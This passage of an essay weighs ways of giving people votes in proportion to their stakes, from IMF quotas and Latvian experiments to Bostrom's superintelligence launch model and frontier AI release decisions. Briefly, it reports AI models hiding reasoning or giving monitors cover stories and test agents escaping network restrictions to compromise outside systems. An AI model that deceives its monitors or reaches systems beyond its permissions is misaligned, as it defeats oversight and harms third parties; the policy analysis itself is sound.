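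The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that have trouble paying what they owe abroad, uses a more explicit formula. Each member country has a quota, which largely determines its votes, how much it pays in and how much it can ordinarily borrow. The formula that the Fund adopted in 2008 is:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the total for all members. GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent adjusted for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from other countries. Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent slightly reduces the advantage of large economies, so a country with a hundred times another's share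 of every variable has a calculated quota about 79 times as large. The Fund then scales the results to add up to 100 percent, though governments can agree on different quotas.

GDP and reserves, with 55 percent of the weight, mostly reflect how much a country can contribute. Openness and variability are closer to stakes, since they indicate how badly trouble abroad could hurt a country. But the formula measures them in total amounts, not relative to the size of the economy. A small country in a debt crisis may depend on the terms of a loan to keep funding its hospitals and pensions, yet have only a tiny share of the votes. As a measure of stakes, the formula has the same fault as willingness to pay. It is easier to defend as a way to persuade rich countries to provide the money.

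### What people think of weighted votes

Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell (2011), in *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts*, tested reactions to votes weighted by residence. They asked 102 students in Latvia to rank five ways of voting on a construction project, which gave each resident these numbers of votes:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives next to the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
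| Lives elsewhere in the district | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lives elsewhere in the city | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Schemes D and E were the most popular, with no significant difference between them. Equal votes for the whole city (A) or for the district (B) came next, and votes for only the nearest residents (C) came last. Some students learned only where people lived, while others also read that the project would change the price of flats. In the version about losses, prices would fall by €20,000 next to the site and €2,000 elsewhere in the district. Students who read about prices liked E more and B less than the first group did, whether prices would rise or fall. Dimdins and colleagues attribute this to the price information. But the first group read about a housing complex and the others about an industrial park, so the type of project may also explain the difference.

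The experiment is some evidence that people accept unequal votes when the reason is clear. It is weaker evidence that they accept votes in proportion to stakes, because the losses were in a ratio of 10 to 1 to 0 and scheme E gave votes in a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. If 500 people lived next to the site, 20,000 elsewhere in the district and 500,000 in the rest of the city, people with nothing at stake would have 92 percent of the votes under scheme E. The students may have liked E because it gives more votes to people with larger stakes without excluding anyone.

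In the other experiment, 30 students in Stockholm voted on ten local issues in three ways, first with one vote per issue, then with ten votes they could move between issues, and then with 100 votes to divide as they liked. No result switched between yes and no. The students rated the justice of the three methods at 6.9, 5.7 and 6.0 out of 10 respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. When 28 of them later saw the results without knowing which method had produced them, they rated how well each set reflected their opinions at 6.5, 7.0 and 6.9, and the differences were only just significant. The students may have liked the results of flexible voting slightly better than the idea of it, but the sample is too small to say much about an electorate. Neither experiment gave anyone a smaller vote in a real decision.

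### Defending the weights in public

People whose votes count for less may feel insulted. Gosseries considers this a central objection to age weighting, because many older people already feel excluded from society, for instance when they have to end their lives in care homes. Angell replies that equal votes may hurt the self-respect of young people, who have no more power than the old despite having more at stake. That harm seems less likely, since people rarely feel insulted by having the same vote as everyone else.

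Bengtson and Albertsen distinguish whether people should feel insulted by weighted votes from whether they will. They endorse an argument that weighting votes by stakes doesn't imply that anyone is worth less, just as giving the only candy bar to a diabetic child with low blood sugar doesn't make the other child inferior. Most young people can expect to be old one day, too. But they accept that weights have a different meaning in an unjust society. Where people look down on the old, it might be right to give older people more votes to raise their standing.

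Proxies can also be abused. The Supreme Court feared that landowners would invent leases to gain votes, and a government could draw the boundaries of a flood zone to include its supporters. Proxies are harder to manipulate than estimates of people's feelings, but whoever chooses the proxy still has a lot of power.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem with moral competence, the ability to recognise and promote one's own and other people's interests. Adults differ in this ability, but an official finding that someone had little of it would be humiliating. So they would let power vary with competence only where competence can be measured in "publicly defensible ways". An age limit for children passes this test because children acquire the relevant abilities at similar ages and being too young carries no stigma. They would treat everyone above the age limit as equally competent, because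 they see no publicly acceptable way to measure the differences among adults.

They don't apply this test to stakes, but it should carry over in part, because an official finding that a person has little at stake can also be humiliating. Telling the guide that losing the river hardly matters is a judgment about the guide's life. Permanent weights are worse in this respect than weights for a single decision. A shopkeeper who has less say than the farmer over the dam may have more say over a new road, but an 80-year-old with a reduced vote in every election in effect has a lower rank.

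If a proposed measure of stakes fails the test, equal votes still need a public defence, as does any other weighting, including votes of zero. Treating adults as equally competent avoids an insult and may make decisions somewhat worse, but treating the farmer and a distant household as having equal stakes could lead to the farmer losing their home. Extra votes for households in the path of a reservoir would probably pass the test, because anyone can check who lives there and see why it matters. The rules in *Salyer* would fail, since nobody could reasonably have told Ellison that a home 15½ feet below the flood line gave its occupant no stake in flood control.

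## The three measures applied to launching superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. If launching it might kill everyone, everyone is at risk, so we can't identify the people with the most at stake by where they live, as we can with a reservoir. To compare the three measures on this decision, suppose that the only options are to launch now or never, and that launching has a probability p of killing everyone.

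### Forty years or fourteen hundred

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from this choice and considers only people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average if nobody ever launches superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and people would then live another 1,400 years on average. A launch therefore gives each person an expected 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 if p is below about 97 percent.

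The limit depends on the ratio between the two lifespans, so it is lower if a successful launch would add fewer years of life. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Never launching isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

This calculation values a year in the distant future the same as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3 percent a year. Putting that rate into his formula for an immediate launch lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent, because the discount makes most of the 1,400 years worth almost nothing today.

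### Ten years left and sixty

Bostrom points out that old and sick people are more likely to die before a later launch, and that poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain. He concludes that, other things being equal, both groups should prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. Giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date even earlier.

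He doesn't calculate separate stakes for different people, but his model is easy to extend, as the following figures do. Suppose an older person has 10 years left, a younger one has 60, and success would give each of them 1,400 years. At p = 10 percent, a launch gives either of them 1,260 expected years, so the older person's net stake is 1,250 years and the younger person's is 1,200. If votes were proportional to stakes, the older person would have 51 percent of the vote and the younger person 49 percent.

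Their stakes are so close because 1,400 years dwarfs what either of them has now. If success would add only 20 years to each life, the stakes look quite different. In this table, the net stake lets possible gains and losses cancel, while the expected size of the change adds them together:

| Chance that everyone dies | Net stake, older | Net stake, younger | Expected size, older | Expected size, younger |
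|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 for | 12 for | 19 | 24 |
| 25% | 12.5 for | 0 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 5 for | 20 against | 15 | 40 |

At a 25 percent risk, the older person gets all the votes if officials weight them by net stakes, but the younger person gets 63 percent if they use the expected size of the change. The choice of measure therefore determines who has more at stake. As with the dam, the net stake is the better weight for a single vote, but knowing in advance whether the launch would succeed would be worth 15 years to the younger person and only 2.5 to the older one.

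Even with a possible 1,400 years of life, the older and younger person's stakes are close only if distant years are not discounted. At p = 10 percent, with a 3 percent discount rate and a constant yearly risk of death as in Bostrom's model, the older person's net stake is about 22 years and the younger person's is about 8.

The two people can also have similar stakes in whether to launch but very different stakes in when. In his fuller models, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. By his formula, the best wait for an average person is then about nine years. The best time to launch is now for the older person and about 15 years away for the younger one. The older person's net stake in launching now rather than never is 690 years, and the younger one's is 640. But if the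 choice is between launching now and launching in 15 years, the older person has about 450 years at stake in favor of now, and the younger one has about 150 in favor of waiting. Giving each person a single weight for all decisions about superintelligence would get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

Anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off must also decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated. There is only one dose of the treatment, which would let one of them live to 50. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived less. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, so that later years add little. If those years count for nothing and any improvement in the quality of life is ignored, a 75-year-old has no stake in the launch. A 20-year-old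 who would reach 70 anyway has nothing to gain and, at p = 10 percent, an expected 5 years to lose. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people see little value in extreme old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it, which a successful launch might cure.

### Objections to counting life-years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and replaces their actual preferences with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that most people would not accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom is 58, older than most people alive, so under Bostrom's model he should be more impatient than most.

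Part of the explanation may be that extra years lose value as people get more of them. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore adds a curve from health economics on which, before any discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. That lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent. The limit would fall further if extra years lost value faster. For people who reject even a 1 percent risk, extra years must lose value much faster than on this curve, or they must care about something other than their own years.

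Many people care about their children, for example. Bostrom replies that this may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This is plausible for the total, but individual votes can still change. In the last row of the table, the older person gains 5 years from a launch and the younger one loses 20. If they are grandparent and grandchild, and each counts the other's years at half the value of their own, the grandparent's stake becomes 5 − 10 = −5 years and the grandchild's becomes −20 + 2.5 = −17.5 years. The total is still negative, but now both would vote against launching.

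Other critics say that people also want the world to go on after them, or want to live in a world they understand. A comparison shows how much the first wish matters. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Measured by life expectancy, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, where the survivors live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who wants humanity to continue should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. One reply is that choosing people to kill is a different act from allowing a risky technology. But the comparison still shows that a rise in life expectancy isn't enough to make a risk acceptable.

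Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for other work. Haggstrom thinks this lets him distance himself from conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Both points are reasonable. A study of one moral perspective can have a narrow scope, but that scope means nobody should treat 97 percent as the risk that existing people would accept.

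The model's result also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining lifespan to 200 years, the limit would fall to 86 percent. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, but thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The omission is notable given the comparison with surgery, because patients choose surgery for themselves, whereas a launch would affect everyone, including those who refuse. Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own figures give this demand some support. If success would bring everyone 1,400 years and those years count in full, people's stakes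 are almost equal, so votes in proportion to stakes would be close to one person, one vote, and people could use them to reject the launch.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

An economist, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Without AI, he assumes, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The highest acceptable risks, in percent, are:

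| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| Faster | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| Faster still | 1.9 | 2.6 | 27 |

In the first row, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of welfare. In the other two rows, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Halving the death rate raises the limits in these rows so much because it doubles life expectancy to 200, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on longer life, as it does in Bostrom's model.

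Jones adds that poor people would be more willing to take such gambles. The curve behind the second row shows how far their interests could differ from those of the rich. On that curve, a year of life scores 6 for an average American, 4 for someone with a third as much to spend, and 7 for someone with infinite wealth. Suppose a launch would bring everyone infinite wealth but had a 20 percent chance of killing them, and that incomes would stay the same without it. The launch's expected score is 5.6, so the American would lose 0.4, while the poorer person would gain 1.6 and therefore has four times as much at stake.

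Willingness to pay again favors the rich. On the same curve, the American would pay more than 13 times as much as the poorer person to avoid the same small risk of losing a year of life.

The people who build AI may also have unusual attitudes to risk. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. That would explain why they favor a launch, but it would not entitle them to choose that gamble for people who dislike risk.

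In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. He ran 10 million simulations with extinction risks of 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These results suggest that even a small p usually gives people a large stake in safety. A choice between launching now and never also leaves out the option of a later launch, which many people might support after a decade of such spending even if they oppose a launch today.

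Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains from AI will come slowly, because the tasks that machines can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy, whereas harms could come quickly. Suppose that life-extending treatments arrived 15 years after a launch with p = 10 percent. If yearly risks of death stayed constant until then, about 22 percent of people with 10 years left would survive to receive them, compared with 78 percent of those with 60. The older person's net stakes would fall from 1,250 years to about 280, and the younger person's from 1,200 to about 930, leaving the younger person with more than three times as much at stake.

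### Does a shared interest in survival make stakes equal?

A launch that might kill everybody threatens everyone's interest in staying alive. If the interest-based measure has a threshold, everyone passes it and gets the same say, as long as p isn't trivially small. Gould's narrow list of interests, which covers serious threats to human rights, would also include everyone in the world.

If influence depends on the size of the stake, a shared risk isn't enough to give people equal influence. Suppose survival is worth 10 points to each person and p is again 10 percent. A healthy person has 1 point to lose. A patient who would otherwise die within the year has almost nothing to lose and, if success brings a cure, has 9 points to gain. They have the same interest in surviving and face the same launch, but the patient has nine times as much at stake. The shared risk would make their stakes equal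 only if they also had the same prospects without a launch and the same gains from success.

About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 8 in every thousand each year. In a weighted vote among a thousand people, the eight patients would cast 72 votes for a launch and the others 992 against. This assumes that healthy people have no interest in living for centuries. By Feinberg's test for personal goals, most people probably have no such interest, since few have organized their lives around reaching 1,000. But everyone has an interest in being healthy, whether they think about it or not, and ageing eventually destroys health. If a much longer healthy life is worth 2 points, each healthy person can expect to gain 1.8 and lose 1, so everyone should favor the launch. The result switches at about 1.1 points, so it depends mainly on whether a very long life matters at least a ninth as much as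 not dying now.

The benefits may not reach everyone. Suppose only rich people could afford the treatments, and a rich person and a poor one each had 40 years left. At p = 10 percent, the rich person could expect to gain 1,220 years and the poor one to lose 4. If votes were proportional to these net stakes, one rich person could outvote 300 poor people and impose a risk of death on all of them. As with the polluted air in Bolivia, a right against serious harm would protect poor people better, and so would guaranteed access to the treatments. Bostrom notes that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but doesn't include this in his model.

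Jones observes that, for each individual, a 10 percent chance of extinction is the same as the death of 10 percent of the population, since both mean a 10 percent chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and an interest-based measure can explain why. When one person dies, their children may live on and others may continue their work, but extinction ends these too. A woman with a year to live may have spent her life protecting a forest or bringing up a family. In an extinction, she would lose that year and everything she hoped would survive her. Counting such interests brings the stakes of old and young people closer together than counting years does.

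### Plans, options and loss of control

Everyone also has something to lose under the autonomy-based measure, because death ends every plan. The gain from success is less clear. The measure counts only the plans that people already have, and hardly anyone has plans for the year 3000, so it leaves out most of the 1,400 years that produce Bostrom's result. Success might even wreck some plans, because superintelligence could take over work that people have trained for.

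As an example, take a trainee surgeon and a retired patient who is too ill to finish writing a family history. With invented scores from 0 to 10, and a score of 0 for death, their net stakes at p = 10 percent are:

| | Never launch | Success | Net stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's plans | 8 | 5 | 3.5 against |
| Patient's plans | 5 | 9 | 3.1 for |
| Surgeon's options | 7 | 10 | 2 for |
| Patient's options | 2 | 10 | 7 for |

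If only plans count, the surgeon and the patient have nearly equal stakes on opposite sides. If the range of available lives counts, both should favor a launch, and the patient has more than three times as much at stake as the surgeon. The surgeon's case is difficult because new opportunities may do little to console someone who has just lost the one they chose.

A failed launch could also leave people alive but no longer in charge. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. For development at full speed, Gan uses a 75 percent chance of this outcome, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This figure can't be compared directly with Bostrom's 97 percent, which is a limit on the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might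 not kill everyone, and infers that people who care about life expectancy could accept an even higher chance of misalignment, plausibly as high as 100 percent.

This inference fails under an autonomy-based measure. Suppose a launch has a 25 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and a 45 percent chance of leaving people alive under the control of AI. If those survivors live out their normal 40 years, the launch gives an average person 368 expected years instead of 40. But suppose the person's options score 6 now, 10 after success and only 1 under the control of AI. The launch then lowers the expected score from 6 to 2.95, so by this measure the person should oppose it. The two measures differ on whether the person should support the launch, as well as on how much is at stake.

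Life under the control of AI might not be so restricted. A benign system could keep people healthy and rich, and let them choose among many kinds of work and places to live, while making every important decision about their common future. If their options then scored 8 instead of 1, the expected score would rise to 6.1, and the launch would be very slightly better than no launch. Whether a score of 8 describes their situation correctly depends on what autonomy includes. Warren's idea of self-determination includes helping to govern what people do together, which these people would have completely lost. A measure of personal options would leave out this loss unless it scored collective control separately.

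That score would differ between people because some have much less control to lose. A citizen of a democracy would lose a share in government that someone living under a dictatorship never had. Comparing each person's control before and after the launch would give the person under the dictatorship the smaller stake, even though that person may have hoped for years to win rights that a permanent loss of control would rule out.

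## Whether the measures can guide decisions on frontier AI

Companies make a long series of decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No company or government faces a single choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Companies decide whether to start a larger training run, whether to release the resulting model to the public, and whether to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone who downloads them run the model. They may also keep a model for their own use. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies are debating whether to do this with future frontier models, because many no longer believe the strongest models are safe to release.

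To weight people's influence over these decisions by their stakes, somebody would need a list of options, a baseline, probabilities, estimates of the effects on particular groups, and a neutral body to do the measuring. Much of this is missing:

| | Options | Baseline | Probabilities | Groups with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Depend on later decisions | Rivals may train anyway | Nobody has a model to test yet | Hard to name |
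| Public release | Fairly clear, and reversible | Similar models may be on sale | Some evidence from tests | Users, some occupations, likely victims of misuse |
| Published weights | Clear, but permanent | Depends on who publishes first | Users can remove safeguards | The same, plus victims of altered copies |
| Internal use only | Often omit not building the model | Rivals may do the same | Outsiders see little evidence | Staff, and outsiders hard to name in advance |

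### Options

Publishing weights is the most clear-cut of the four decisions, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A public release can take more forms, such as access for vetted customers only, but a company can list the options and can withdraw the model later.

Comparing only internal use and public release of a model leaves out the option of never building it, which makes internal use look like the cautious choice. Suppose someone with no connection to the company scores a world without the new model at 60, internal use at 50 and public release at 52. This person has 2 points at stake in whether the company releases the model, but 10 in whether it trains a model for internal use. As with the two dam sites, using the small stake in the release decision is fair only if the large stake counted in the earlier decision to train the model.

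Mills reports that staff are also debating whether to train new models at all, so not building is a real option. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky private uses as well as public releases.

The training decision may therefore involve the largest stakes, but it is also the one for which all three measures have the least information, because nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do or what the company will do with it. Suppose the same person scores publication of the weights at 20, and thinks the company is equally likely to publish them or keep the model inside the company. The training run then has an expected score of 35, so the person's stake in it is 25. A believable promise never to publish the weights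 or release the model would cut that stake to 10.

### Rivals who may build it anyway

A company's decision matters less if its rivals will build the same system regardless. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that each company can slow only its own pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, cites this problem as a reason for changing an earlier commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It now argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company has in effect changed its baseline from a world without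 its model to the world its rivals would create if it paused.

How much the baseline matters depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five laboratories are each about to train a similar model. If each run adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, the total is 10 points, and each person has a fifth of their total stake in each run. But if a single run creates the whole 10 percent risk, no run changes the risk as long as the other four go ahead. On all three measures, everyone then has nothing at stake in any one of the five decisions, even though they have a great deal at stake in all five together.

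An interest-based threshold can fail even when the risks add up. If people get a say only in decisions that expose them to at least a 3 percent chance of death, nobody gets a say in any of a series of runs that each fall below 3 percent but together expose everyone to a 10 percent chance.

The baseline should depend on who is deciding. A company acting alone can reasonably compare its run with what its rivals would do without it. Governments that could stop all five runs should compare them with no runs at all.

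Under Anthropic's policy, if the company finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major role, the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must all approve the decision.

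The baseline for publishing a model's weights also depends on whether another company has already published the weights of a similar model. A second release of a dangerous model's weights may change very little, even if the first changed a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported that, under OpenAI's rules, the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That is consistent with measuring stakes by the difference a release makes, but it leaves OpenAI to judge how similar the rival's model is.

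### Probabilities

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Jones ran simulations that set the risk at 2 percent or less. To weight votes on a single training run, somebody would also have to decide how much of the danger comes from that run.

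Companies can test a finished model, but the tests may become less reliable as models improve. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story that satisfies the people monitoring them. Anthropic warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, they may also produce much of the analysis used in risk assessments, so assessors should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

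The welfare-based measure is most affected by this uncertainty, because it multiplies the probability by very large gains and losses. In the calculations with life-years, even which person had more at stake depended on the assumptions. An interest-based threshold only requires knowing whether the chance of death is above some minimum. An autonomy-based measure requires a separate estimate of the chance that people survive but lose control, and a score for the lives they would then lead.

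### Effects on particular groups

Public release is the easiest of the four decisions to analyze by group. If a model translates well, translators may lose work, and labour statistics can show how many translators there are and what they earn. An interest-based measure works best here because it can start with interests such as livelihood, health and safety.

Equivalent income would require surveys of what people in each group would give up to avoid the change. The plan measure requires knowing how central translating is to each translator's life, and nobody could find that out for every occupation before every release. The options measure is more practical, because officials could look at what other work is available.

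Internal use affects outsiders too, but often nobody can identify them beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. To include these victims in advance, a list of people with a stake in the tests would have had to cover everyone whose computers the agents might reach.

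### A neutral body

Outside assessors have started to work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. Anthropic says that it will choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but that this kind of review has no well-established organizations or procedures.

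Such assessors could help estimate the chance that a model escapes human control, but that expertise gives them no special authority to decide how a translator's livelihood compares with a patient's hope of a cure. For a welfare-based measure, they would have to choose how quickly the value of additional money or years of life declines. For an interest-based measure, they would have to write the list of interests. For the plan measure, they would have to judge what matters most in strangers' lives, which is more intrusive and harder for others to check.

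### What companies and laws measure now

Companies mostly measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause in total. OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a way to measure and protect against severe harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This result is useful for judging the model, but it doesn't measure whether a hospital's patients have more at stake in the release than a bank's customers. The framework may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging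 Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

Anthropic's policy comes closer to measuring effects on people, because it requires regular Risk Reports that go beyond capabilities. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says these reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, and the first report assessed several categories of catastrophic risk.

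The reports must also cover some internal models, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. But the reports don't have to include an estimate of who would bear the risks and who would benefit. A release that endangered everyone slightly could have the same overall risk as one that endangered a single country severely.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also focuses on total risk. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar California law.

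Of the requirements in these rules, the fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU's AI Act come closest to measuring stakes. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance will have to assess certain high-risk systems before using them. They will have to list the categories of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms it might do to each.

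For example, a welfare office that used AI to detect fraud might list single parents and recent immigrants as groups at risk, and describe how a false accusation could leave them without income. This is a rough interest-based measure without scores. But the duty falls on organizations that use a system for a particular purpose, so it doesn't cover a developer's decision to train a model or publish its weights. The duty also doesn't give the people listed a vote.

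### Who takes part in practice

Even a rough list of affected groups is of little use if companies don't involve those groups. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice on participation with what developers do. They analyzed 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

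In their guidance, 26 of the 29 organizations recommended participation as a way to shift power over AI toward the people it affects. In the survey, however, 28 percent of practitioners said their system affected the general public, and only 4 percent had involved the public. So at most one in seven of those who thought they were affecting the public had involved it. Similarly, 32 percent said their system would affect people who didn't use it, and 11 percent had involved such people.

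Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve groups they expected their system to affect. They found no significant difference for users, other affected people or the public. The most common reasons for involving anyone were commercial, such as understanding what customers need. Only 11 percent of practitioners chose giving affected people agency as a reason. Most interviewees said outsiders mainly came in late, when there was already something to show them, and none described setting a system's goals with the people it would affect.

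The respondents were mostly men based in the UK, and the survey covered AI developers in general, so the percentages may not hold for frontier laboratories. Kallina and colleagues suspect that their recruitment attracted people who were already interested in participation. If so, ordinary practice may be worse than the survey found. The results suggest that better measurement alone would change little, because developers often knew their system affected people and still didn't involve them. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest legal incentives, such as an assessment at the start of development that reports how affected communities helped choose the system's goals.

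In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a paper from the field of social choice (the mathematical study of collective decisions), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points in AI development where a group could decide by vote, from authorizing a use to approving deployment. They question whether such votes should satisfy anonymity, the requirement to treat all voters alike, because an AI system may affect some people much more than others.

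But they leave open who the stakeholders are and how to assess their relative importance. They suggest that a democratic body should choose the weights, such as a council that deliberates with expert advice. The council's members would need votes too, and giving them equal votes is the obvious way to avoid an endless series of councils, each setting the voting weights for the next.

Their most practical suggestion is to agree before development on the tests a system must pass, and to use medians to set the limits. Suppose five groups name the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept, and their answers are 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average is about 2.2 percent and the median is 0.1 percent. If the last group exaggerates and says 50 percent, the average rises to about 10.2 percent, but the median stays the same. Groups therefore have less to gain from taking an extreme position,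 though they would still have to agree on how to tell whether a system meets the limit.

### Rougher uses of stakes

Some uses of stakes need much less information than setting a voting weight does. One is ranking groups only by the order of magnitude of their stakes, which can be enough when the differences are large, as in the housing referendum. Such a ranking is often possible for the ordinary effects of a public release. A translator who may lose a career has far more at stake than a customer who will save a few dollars, whatever the risk of extinction.

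The ranking is less reliable when the main effect is a possible catastrophe. Take the dying patient and the healthy person from the launch example, with survival again the only interest and worth 10 points:

| Chance that everyone dies | Patient | Healthy person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 for | 0.1 against |
| 10% | 9 for | 1 against |
| 50% | 5 for | 5 against |
| 75% | 2.5 for | 7.5 against |

At a risk of 1 percent, the patient has 99 times as much at stake as the healthy person. At 75 percent, the patient has a third as much. Officials who ranked the two would therefore be taking a position on the disputed probability. A sensible rule is to use a ranking only if it holds at both the lowest and the highest estimates that informed people defend. The ranking of the translator and the customer passes this test, but the ranking of the patient and the healthy person may not.

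A threshold for vital interests is less affected by disagreement about the risk. If everybody with at least a one in a thousand chance of dying gets a say, someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can agree that the whole world qualifies. They would disagree only with a person whose estimate was below the threshold. To prevent the problem with the five laboratories, the threshold should apply to the combined risk from all developers. The drawback is that the patient and the healthy person get the same say at every level of risk.

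Another approach is to presume that everyone has an equal stake unless somebody shows a difference, using evidence that the other side can check. This works well when people disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose everyone would gain 1 point if a release went well and lose 100 points if it led to disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 percent expects to gain about half a point and votes for the release. Someone who puts it at 2 percent expects to lose about 1 point and votes against. Officials can allocate the votes without deciding who is right, because everyone has the same stake whatever the true probability is.

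Translators could rebut the presumption with figures on lost work, and so gain a larger say in how a company releases a model. The patients would find this harder, because the size of their extra stake depends on the disputed probability. If the risk is 1 percent, treating them like everyone else ignores a very large difference in stakes. But current practice is much further from proportionality, since company executives make most of these decisions and the public has no vote.

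Finally, officials could review a decision's effects after deployment and correct mistakes. This suits public releases, because people can report harms and the company can change or withdraw the model. Anthropic also promises to revisit some decisions to use models internally and discuss whether they still seem reasonable given new information.

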